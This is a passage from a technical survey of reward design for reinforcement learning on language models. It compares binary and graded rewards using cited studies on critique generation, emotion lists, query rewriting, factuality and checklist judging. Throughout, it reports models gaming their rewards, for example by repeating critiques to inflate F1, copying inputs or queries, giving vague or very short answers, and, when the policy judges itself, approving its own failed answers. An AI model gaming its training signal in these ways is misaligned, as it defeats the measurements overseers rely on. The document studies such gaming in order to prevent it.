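With recall as the reward, the model learned to write far too many critiques. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. If a person made two points, a list of twenty that includes both has a recall of 1 but an F1 of only 0.18, because the other eighteen match nothing.

Recall had looked better than F1 in an earlier test on 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand. The strongest comparing model got 46 right using recall and 42 using F1. But none of those critiques came from a model trained to maximise recall, so the test could not show what such a model would write.

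The researchers chose F1, but in long training runs the model gamed that too, by repeating the same critique. Answers became extremely long, the reward for critiques rose, and the reward for naming the better answer fell. Repetition can raise F1 if the comparing model counts each repeat as a new match. Suppose a person made two points and the model makes one of them plus a wrong one. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.5. Repeating the right point once raises precision to 2/3 and F1 to 0.57. In the paper's main design, a critique earns a bonus when F1 exceeds 0.5, so one repeat would be enough to earn it.

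BLEU and ROUGE clip their counts so that repeating matching text doesn't keep raising the score. Wang and colleagues instead told the model making the comparisons to check for repeated arguments first, but they don't report how well this worked.

#### Lists of emotions, and three length penalties

A similar problem appeared in a model that lists the emotions shown in a video clip, without being limited to a fixed set of words. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded the model with the field's standard score, which compares the list with human labels after grouping words of similar meaning. Synonyms don't affect the score, but each additional emotion is another chance to match a label, so the model learned to write long lists.

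Lian and colleagues tried three penalties. If the model lists n words and the human labels contain m, with n greater than m, the program multiplies the score by one of

1 / (n − m + 1), m / n, or log m / log n

With three labels (m = 3), a list of six words (n = 6) keeps 25%, 50% or 61% of its score under the three penalties. The second penalty multiplies the score by m/n, which would turn pure recall into precision, since (matches / m) · (m / n) = matches / n. The logarithmic penalty is the mildest in this example, but with a single label, log m is 0, so any list of two or more words earns nothing.

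| Penalty | Score, single run | Score, mean of three runs | Overlong lists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.39 | – | Yes |
| log m / log n | 68.05 | 68.00 | No |
| m / n | 67.79 | 68.05 | No |
| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 67.60 | 67.74 | No |

Supervised training on the same data gave 62.84, so reinforcement learning kept most of its gain under all three penalties. Lian and colleagues advise against the strictest penalty, which made the reward deteriorate. The model trained without a penalty scored higher than the penalized models, but this is poor evidence of quality because the test uses the same measure that encouraged the long lists.

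Tests of whether the model can tell positive from negative sentiment are more informative. On four sets of clips, it scored between 0.2 and 1.9 points lower than its supervised predecessor. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to the model naming too many fine-grained emotions. The results appear to come from the run with the logarithmic penalty, so the penalty may have shortened the lists of emotions without fully solving this problem.

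### Copied and repeated words

Overlap with a reference also rewards copying when the prompt contains words that the reference is sure to use. In CommonGen, an older task of this kind, the model gets a few words and has to write a sensible sentence that includes all of them. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, trained a 220-million-parameter model on this task, using BLEU, ROUGE and similar measures as rewards in separate runs. Without supervised training first, the model learned simply to repeat parts of the input.

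That can raise the reward. Suppose the input is "police, gunman, street" and the reference is "the police chased the gunman down the street". The bare list "police gunman street" gets a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.55. A proper sentence, "a gunman ran from police in the street", gets 0.38, because it has more words that don't match and puts the gunman before the police.

The KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model, was also part of the problem. The starting model could not do the task at all, so, according to Ramamurthy and colleagues, the penalty pulled the policy towards nonsense. They got less repetition when they first trained the model on human-written sentences and then measured drift from that version.

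Adding reinforcement learning to supervised training improved the automatic measures on CommonGen, but human raters did not prefer the results. Ramamurthy and colleagues suggest that such disagreements may come from gaming that the automatic measures miss.

#### Repetition under a raw BM25 score

A BM25 score looks even easier to game when the model writes the query. This is inferred from the formula, since there is no known example from training on a raw BM25 score. In the volcano collection, a query of "erupted" repeated twenty times scores 8.92 in Lucene, while "volcano erupted" scores 0.659. Training on this score would reward a policy for writing until it reached its length limit.

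A query that repeats "erupted" twenty times would still find the target. But the policy also gains reward by repeating "volcano", which leaves the target further behind, as in the repetitive query.

An engine with k3 = 8 would weaken the incentive to repeat a word. The twentieth "erupted" would add about a tenth as much as the first, so the policy would gain more by adding other words from the target document. Dividing the score by the number of words in the query instead would remove the gain from repetition, since twenty copies would score 0.446, the same as one. But "volcano erupted" would score only 0.330, so the policy would have a reason to drop every word except the highest-scoring one.

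### An all-or-nothing check for factual errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, present the strongest experimental evidence for a binary reward. They wanted two Qwen3 models (4 and 8 billion parameters) to make fewer factual errors without losing other abilities.

The training prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and each is stored with up to ten relevant web pages. During training, BM25 picks the eight stored passages that best match a rollout, and a model with 32 billion parameters checks the rollout for contradictions with them. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any. An answer with 29 correct statements and one wrong date therefore gets 0, but a statement that the passages neither support nor contradict doesn't lower the reward.

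VeriScore, the graded alternative, used a language model to split the answer into claims and check each one. The reward is the share of claims that the passages support. An answer with eight supported claims and two false ones gets 0.8. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises that to 0.9, while the binary reward stays at 0 until the false claims are removed.

The first two rows of the table give the percentages of wrong claims in long answers and of wrong answers to short questions. The last row covers ten tests, including AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare answers to everyday requests.

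| Measure | 8B: start | 8B: graded | 8B: binary | 4B: start | 4B: graded | 4B: binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims, long answers | 61.9 | 40.6 | 37.5 | 66.2 | 46.9 | 37.7 |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6 | 42.3 | 27.6 | 68.7 | 62.2 | 41.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 | 41.7 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
| Average of ten ability tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 57.5 | 58.2 |

Both rewards reduced errors, and the binary reward reduced them more. The largest side effect was that the graded reward lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score. Chen and colleagues found that this model tended to replace details with vague, general statements, which are easy to support but not very useful. Performance on mathematics and coding changed little under either reward.

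The model trained on the binary reward mostly cut wrong claims and answers. In short biographies, total claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the model answered "I don't know" 55.2% of the time when the prompt allowed it. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the other reported figures imply that right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the model had to guess, its accuracy was as high as before.

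#### Why a pass mark can preserve other qualities

The KL penalty helps to explain these results. With a penalty of strength β, training aims to maximise the average reward minus β times the drift from the starting model π₀. The policy that does this best is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( R(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Under a binary reward, all passing texts have the same R. Their probabilities relative to each other therefore stay as they were in the starting model, so a detailed correct answer doesn't lose ground to a vague correct one.

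A graded reward multiplies the odds between two texts by exp((R₁ − R₂)/β). At β = 0.001, the value that Chen and colleagues used for the larger model, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so a small, meaningless difference in a graded reward can come to dominate the output. Actual training stops far from the ideal this formula describes, and GRPO's division changes the effective strength of the penalty.

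#### How fair was the comparison?

Chen and colleagues stopped training on VeriScore after 1,000 steps, while their other runs typically lasted 2,000. They stopped a run once any ability test had dropped by more than 10%, because further training would have damaged the model. Longer training on this graded reward might have reduced errors more, but it would presumably also have weakened other abilities further. The reported drop on AlpacaEval is already 23% in relative terms, well past the 10% limit.

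Besides having more possible values than the binary reward, VeriScore requires the passages to support the text's claims, while the binary reward only requires the absence of a contradiction. VeriScore also depends on a language model to split the text into claims.

In a closer comparison, the same checking model still judged whole answers but rated them from 0 to 10. The policy then exploited the checking model's bias towards certain styles. This supports the view that partial credit itself causes some of the harm, although Chen and colleagues show the result only as points on a chart.

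### Ways to pass a binary test

The reward in this experiment was not immune to gaming. With a weak KL penalty, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, which seldom contradict anything. A strict pass mark creates this incentive by itself. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others:

| Claims in the answer | Chance of passing the binary test | Average share of correct claims |
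|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 90% |

The graded score is the same for every length, but the binary reward strongly favours short answers. If 10% of the starting model's answers contained 3 claims each and the rest contained 30, keeping only the answers that passed would raise the share of short ones to 66%. The binary reward can therefore greatly change the mix of long and short texts, even though it preserves the balance among texts that pass.

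Raising β from 0.001 to 0.003 prevented the very short answers. Chen and colleagues used 0.001 for the larger model in their main experiment, so the short answers at that value probably came from the smaller one. A value of β that works for one model may therefore fail for another.

#### Low pass marks and lucky guesses

Making a graded score binary doesn't remove its weaknesses. When Chen and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for any VeriScore above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, other abilities still declined. An answer with two supported claims and four false ones scores 0.33 and gets no reward. Adding three safe, true claims raises the score to 0.56, which earns the full reward even though all four false claims remain. Requiring that the answer contain no contradictions was at least as important as using only two values.

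A binary reward can also be too easy to win by chance. A judge that guesses which of two answers is better will be right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues checked the critiques behind correct choices and found flaws in 44% of those from one specialised judge with 7 billion parameters, and in 26% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In mathematics, correct answers seldom came with invalid reasoning, since a wrong derivation is unlikely to produce exactly the right number.

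Training on the choice alone also made the critiques formulaic. They relied on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear", and contained 1,633 different adjectives and verbs. Critiques from a model that also earned a reward for matching human points contained 4,436. That additional reward raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its own seven scores.)

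#### Copying the original query

In search, the simplest way for a policy to get a good reward may be to leave the query unchanged. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to rewrite queries for a neural retriever, with nDCG@10 as the basic reward. When they reproduced earlier methods on HotpotQA, the policy tended to end up copying the user's query word for word.

The original queries had an nDCG@10 of 66.3, compared with 63.7 for the untrained model's rewrites. Copying the query therefore scored better than the average rewrite, so training made copies more likely. Once every rollout in a group is the same copy, no gradient moves the policy away from copying.

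A copied query retrieves as well as its score indicates, although Wang and colleagues call this copying reward hacking. The problem is that the policy never finds a better query. Their best rewriter reached 69.6 on HotpotQA, so better queries did exist.

A binary reward would not prevent copying. Under hit@1, a copy of the original query earns the full reward whenever that query already ranks the target first, and no rewrite can earn more. nDCG at least leaves room for improvement when a relevant document ranks below its ideal position. The problem would be common on easy question sets, such as the one Bansal and colleagues used, where most of the original questions already retrieved an answer.

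SAGE used two remedies, a prompt that encourages new wordings and a small deduction for an exact copy. Wang and colleagues compared them on HotpotQA:

| Setting | Queries changed | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows an unchanged query | 50.9% | 67.1 |
| Prompt encourages exploration | 95.1% | 69.4 |
| The same, with 0.02 deducted for a copy | 99.8% | 69.2 |

The prompt prevented most of the copying. The deduction removed almost all the remaining copies but did not improve retrieval, perhaps because some original queries were already the best available.

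GRPO can magnify even a deduction of 0.02 because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group has seven copies and one rewrite, and all eight retrieve equally well, the rewrite gets the same advantage as a lone success among eight. If all eight are copies, the deduction has no effect because they all lose the same amount. The deduction also applies only to exact copies, so a policy could avoid it by adding a comma, and the share of changed queries would include that query.

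#### Copying the target

If the prompt shows the target document, the policy can use an even simpler method and copy the whole text as its query. With the query "the volcano in the north erupted at dawn", the target gets a BM25 score of 1.99 and the best competitor gets 0.52. The copy gets hit@1 and a perfect nDCG, as well as perfect ROUGE and BLEU scores if the target is the reference.

Some tasks reward a policy for writing a question about a document, or a description of it, that retrieves the document. In these tasks, neither a binary nor a graded retrieval reward can distinguish a useful description from a copy, so the trainer has to hide the document from the policy or penalize copied phrases. Penalizing only exact copies would be too narrow, because the policy could leave out one word and still get the reward.

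### The KL penalty and outside tests

Length and copy penalties only work against tricks the trainer has anticipated. The KL penalty is more general because it discourages any large change in behaviour. Ramamurthy and colleagues measured its effect on a task where GPT-2, an early language model, continues film reviews and a classifier rewards positive sentiment. Perplexity, in the last column, is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability, so a rise suggests less natural writing.

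| Training | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |

The penalty kept the writing about as natural as the starting model's but removed roughly two thirds of the measured gain in sentiment. It penalizes gaming and real improvement alike, since both move the policy away from the starting model. Its strength therefore has to be set to suit the task, and it helps only if the starting model is worth staying close to, which was not true on CommonGen.

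Trainers can detect gaming that penalties miss by testing on something other than the reward. In the factuality experiment, the graded reward lowered the error rate but also worsened results on AlpacaEval, which the error rate alone would not have shown. Chen and colleagues also measured factual errors with a procedure that used different models from the binary reward and required evidence to support each claim. A policy that had merely learned to make claims that the stored pages could not contradict would have done badly on that test.

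Outside tests are less independent when trainers also use them to decide when to stop training. Chen and colleagues based their stopping rule on the same ten ability tests they report, so the reported scores may be slightly higher than the trained models would get on new tests.

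## Can binary and graded rewards be combined?

A trainer who adds a graded bonus to a binary reward usually wants to speed up learning without changing what the policy finally learns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is guaranteed. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Each step then earns an extra reward of

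F = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where the discount factor γ sets how much a reward loses for each step of delay. Adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever Φ is. Apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other change can make a worse policy come out best, unless the trainer knows more about the task.

### Why a bonus at the end of a text is different

With γ = 1, the extra rewards for a text add up to Φ(full text) − Φ(prompt), because the intermediate terms cancel as they do with incremental BLEU rewards. The prompt's potential is the same for every rollout, but the full text's potential varies. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this leftover term can change the best policy in tasks that end, as writing a text does. In his example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100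 and a potential of 10. The totals become 1,000 and 110, so training favors the ending with a reward of 0. To prevent this, the trainer has to set the potential of every final state to 0.

A similarity bonus at the end of a text breaks that rule because it acts as a final potential equal to the similarity. A trainer could follow the rule by rewarding similarity as the text grows and subtracting the whole amount at the last token. The total would then differ from the original reward only by a constant, which has no effect on GRPO if it computes one advantage from that total. A group in which every rollout fails would therefore still produce no gradient. As with incremental BLEU, only learning rules that use the timing of rewards could benefit.

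### Adding a weighted bonus

A bonus that changes the objective may still be useful. Suppose the reward is

R = hit@1 + w · s

where s is a similarity between 0 and 1. A success earns at least 1 and a failure at most w, so if w is below 1, no failure can earn more than a success. A policy that found the best text for every prompt would therefore always succeed where success is possible.

Training, however, raises the average reward, which is the success rate plus w times the average similarity. With w = 0.5, raising the average similarity from 0.3 to 0.5 adds as much reward as raising the success rate from 1% to 11%. When a policy seldom succeeds, its similarity is probably easier to raise than its success rate.

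Under GRPO, lowering w often has no effect. The table compares two groups of eight queries, drawn from three of the volcano queries, with ROUGE-1 as the similarity measure. One group has one discriminating query, four generic ones and three repetitive ones. The other has four generic and four repetitive queries, so none finds the target.

| Query | ROUGE-1 | Advantage with one success, w = 0.5 | Advantage with one success, w = 0.01 | Advantage with no success, either w |
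|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 0.250 | +2.55 | +2.65 | – |
| Generic | 0.500 | −0.12 | −0.37 | +1.00 |
| Repetitive | 0.125 | −0.69 | −0.38 | −1.00 |

The generic query loses probability when the group contains a success. When the group contains none, the query gets an advantage of +1 at either weight, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels w. At a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups contain no success, so the policy would train mostly on ROUGE-1, and w would not reduce that signal. Without the division, the generic query's advantage in the failing group would be 0.09 at w = 0.5 and 0.002 at w = 0.01, so lowering w would weaken the ROUGE-1 signal as intended.

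Weighted sums have a longer history in image captioning. Networks trained on CIDEr tended to write captions that suited many pictures, such as "A vase with flowers sitting on a table". Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Show, Tell and Discriminate*, added a term for how well a caption picks out its own image:

R = CIDEr − α · max( 0, m − s(own image) + s(best competing image) )

Here s is the similarity between the caption and an image, and the competing images come from the same training batch. The penalty is zero once the caption fits its own image better than any competing image by a margin m. It is therefore graded, but unlike a raw similarity it also depends on the competing images.

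On the MSCOCO photographs, the retrieval term raised CIDEr from 112.7 to 114.6. Adding images without human captions, whose only reward was the retrieval term, raised it to 117.1. With α = 4 instead of 1, CIDEr was only 113.7. The share of captions that retrieved their own image first rose from 27.5% to 33.0%, although the network that measured this also supplied the reward. The share of unique captions rose from 61.6% to 72.3%, which is a more independent sign that the captions became more specific.

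This sum worked because each term made up for a weakness in the other. Both terms were graded and the network could already write decent captions, so the result can't show whether adding a bonus makes a binary reward useful for training when that reward is almost always zero.

### Grading within successes and within failures

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combined the two rewards in a way that keeps right and wrong answers apart. Their method, HERO, uses a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem and a reward model that scores the whole solution. It sorts each prompt's rollouts into passes and failures, then rescales the scores within each set:

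z = (score − lowest score in the set) / (highest score in the set − lowest)

R = −α + 2α · z for failures

R = 1 − β + 2β · z for passes

With α and β at 0.05, failing answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing answers receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose the reward model scores two passing answers at 2 and 6 and two failing answers at 3 and 9. The passing answers receive 0.95 and 1.05, and the failing answers receive −0.05 and 0.05, even though a failing answer had the highest reward model score.

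Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems at a time. "Easy" problems have answers that the program can check reliably, while "hard" ones are meant to have answers in awkward formats. They selected the hard problems by taking generated answers that failed the check, so some may simply be difficult. The table gives average accuracy on four tests with easily checked answers and two tests that GPT-4o marked:

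| Training problems | Tests | Before | Reward model only | Binary | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easily checked | 48.2 | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy | Hard to check | 47.1 | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard | Easily checked | 48.2 | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard | Hard to check | 47.1 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easily checked | 48.2 | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 47.1 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

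HERO scored highest in every row. With a second model, OctoThinker-8B, it beat the better of the two single rewards by 2.0 to 5.6 points in the same six comparisons.

Part of the largest gain, from 57.1 to 66.3, may not depend on partial credit, because a binary reward from a language model that judged whether answers were right reached 62.5. On the easily checked tests, though, that reward reached only 58.1, compared with HERO's 62.0.

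A weighted sum of the two signals did no better than the binary reward. Across three weights, it scored 55.9 to 58.7 on the easily checked tests and 60.2 to 61.4 on HardVerify-Math, one of the two tests that are harder to check. The binary reward scored 58.3 and 61.0, and HERO scored 62.0 and 73.2. The scale of the reward model's scores may explain the weighted sum's results. The average score exceeded 30 in some runs, so unless Tao and colleagues rescaled the scores before adding them, a wrong answer could easily receive a higher reward than a right one.

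Grading failures seems to matter more than grading successes. The version that graded only failures scored 61.4 on the easily checked tests and 68.4 on HardVerify-Math. What appears to be the version that graded only successes scored 59.4 and 62.2. Using a reward model ten times as large made little difference.

HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. This raised accuracy from 60.8 to 62.0 on the easily checked tests and from 69.4 to 73.2 on HardVerify-Math, which has only 250 problems. With the formula as written in the paper, GRPO's division would cancel this weight, just as it would cancel Ahmadi and colleagues' bonus for questions with many criteria. The weighting could only have helped if the program applied it to the advantages or left out the division.

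#### What happens when every answer fails

HERO rescales the reward model's scores linearly within each set. If all the rollouts fail, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels the rescaling, and the advantages are the same as if the reward model were the only reward. The bound α therefore limits the reward model's influence only in groups that contain a success.

This is a concern because the reward model was easy to game on hard problems. When Tao and colleagues trained on it alone, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard mathematics test, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and nearly zero by step 150. HERO's reported results show no such collapse. But with Qwen, HERO's lead over training on the reward model alone was much smaller on hard problems, where more groups presumably failed completely,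 than on easy ones. This pattern did not appear with OctoThinker.

### Partial credit from a checklist

Many requests have several requirements, such as "write three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word travel". A binary reward gives credit only if the answer meets all of them, while a checklist reward gives credit for the share it meets. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) examines when the checklist reward is the better choice if the judge is a language model that sometimes makes mistakes.

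They take full success as the true goal. With K requirements, S is 1 if the answer meets them all and 0 otherwise, and the relaxation gap is

Δ = (share of requirements met) − S

A complete answer has a gap of 0, and an answer that meets two of three requirements has a gap of 2/3. Averaging K separate judgments reduces random error, but rewarding incomplete answers adds a systematic error that grows with Δ.

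Let p be the chance that a judge of the whole answer accepts a complete one, and q the chance that it rejects an incomplete one. Let p′ and q′ be the same chances when it judges a single requirement. Dash and colleagues prove that the checklist's update is at least as close to the ideal one, in mean squared error, if

p′ ≥ p, for a complete answer

(1 − q′ + (p′ + q′ − 1) · Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q, for an incomplete answer

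The proof assumes that the judge's errors on different requirements are independent. Errors that tend to occur together would reduce the benefit of averaging. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a checklist can help even when they are not met.

Dash and colleagues measured these chances for a judge with 20 billion parameters. It accepted 48% of complete answers when judging them whole, and 87% of met requirements when judging them one at a time. It rejected 66% of incomplete answers and 72% of unmet requirements. At these rates, the condition for complete answers holds easily, but the condition for an incomplete answer with eight requirements holds only if the answer meets three or fewer. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover near misses, which get the most partial credit.

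If the judge of the whole answer makes no mistakes, its update is already ideal, and a checklist can at best match it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to add partial credit to hit@1, which a search engine can compute exactly. It also does not account for the usual reason for partial credit, which is that a group of eight failures produces no gradient. Under the theorem, such a group counts as having no error.

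In the main experiment, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists and GRPO trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Command R7B. The table gives its scores on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check:

| Training reward | Judge with 20 billion parameters | Judge with 120 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer (binary) | 80.8 | 85.6 |
| Checklist (graded) | 84.2 | 85.0 |

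The starting model scored 73.9, and training it on exact, rule-based checks raised the score to 88.9. The checklist helped with the smaller judge but not with the larger one, which fits the theory if larger judges make fewer errors. Each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so even the 3.4-point gain is fairly uncertain.

The quality of the checklist made a larger difference. In shorter runs with the smaller judge, checklists written by the untrained policy gave 75.1, those by DeepSeek-R1 gave 82.4, and the true list of requirements gave 85.9.

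Dash and colleagues also let the policy judge its own answers. Without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps, while its measured reward rose. The same network wrote and judged the answers, so it could raise the reward by approving more of them. With three safeguards, the score reached 77.0 after 100 steps: labelled examples for the judge, repeated votes and a penalty for approving failed answers.

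The reward in this self-judging version combines binary and graded credit. An answer earns 1 if it meets every requirement and a fixed fraction of its checklist score otherwise. If that fraction is one half, an answer that meets seven of eight requirements earns 0.44, so meeting the last one adds 0.56, compared with 0.125 under the checklist score alone. This gives the policy a stronger reason to meet every requirement, although the fraction cancels out in a GRPO group where every answer fails.

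### Starting with a graded reward and switching

A trainer can also use the rewards one after the other. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on puzzles that require a model to write a program in an invented language to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of them in 128 attempts. The binary reward required the program to pass every test case, and the graded reward was the share of test cases passed.

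| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Binary throughout | No progress |
| Graded throughout | Levelled off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| Graded, then binary | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 steps after the switch, then a rapid rise to nearly 100% |

Partial credit probably levelled off because a program can pass many tests without the key idea. For example, if the task is to accept tapes that contain a certain colour sequence, a program that rejects every tape passes all the tests where the sequence is missing.

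The graded stage could help even though it produced almost no complete solutions. Each training step used 768 programs. If one in 10,000 were fully correct, training with the binary reward would produce a success about every 13 steps, or about 35 in 450 steps. In a group of 16, a lone success gets an advantage of 3.9, so these rare programs would have a strong effect on training.

Sun and colleagues report the same sudden improvement with other models and other kinds of problems. The long flat stretch makes the method awkward to use, because a trainer who stopped 400 steps after the switch would conclude that the method had failed.

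### Changing the prompts instead

The main alternative is to keep the binary reward and choose prompts on which the policy sometimes succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) compared this, on a graph-search task, with methods that use denser rewards, better credit assignment or incentives for variety. Those methods all failed when the starting model never found a correct answer. Adding easier examples to the training set let the model eventually solve the hard task, with no change to the learning algorithm.

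This result seems to conflict with the success of the graded stage on the robot puzzles. Most likely, partial credit helps only when earning more of it helps the model reach complete solutions. Passing more test cases apparently had this effect on the robot puzzles, at least for the first 100 steps. Easier prompts avoid the need to find a suitable measure of partial credit, but the trainer must be able to make easier versions that require the same skill.

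For search, a trainer could make hit@1 easier to achieve early in training by starting with a small collection of documents and gradually enlarging it. A random ranking puts the target first 10% of the time among ten documents, but 0.01% among 10,000. The reward would still mean that the target ranked first, though words that single out a document among ten may not do so among 10,000.

Dynamic sampling is an alternative to HERO for handling groups whose binary rewards are all equal and therefore provide no gradient. It replaces those groups with new ones. Tao and colleagues did not include it in their baselines, so some of HERO's gain might be achievable without a reward model. Dynamic sampling would not have helped on the robot puzzles, where hardly any group would have contained a success. It also would not correct a judge's mistakes, the problem that Dash and colleagues' theory addresses.

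A trainer can combine dynamic sampling with a weighted bonus, but should then filter groups by hit@1 rather than total reward. With a graded bonus, total rewards seldom tie, so a filter on the total would keep nearly every group. A filter on hit@1 removes the groups in which GRPO cancels w, including the one where the generic volcano query gained probability. The bonus then adjusts advantages only in groups with both successes and failures, so it no longer helps with prompts the policy never solves. Those prompts would still need easier versions or a graded stage at the start.
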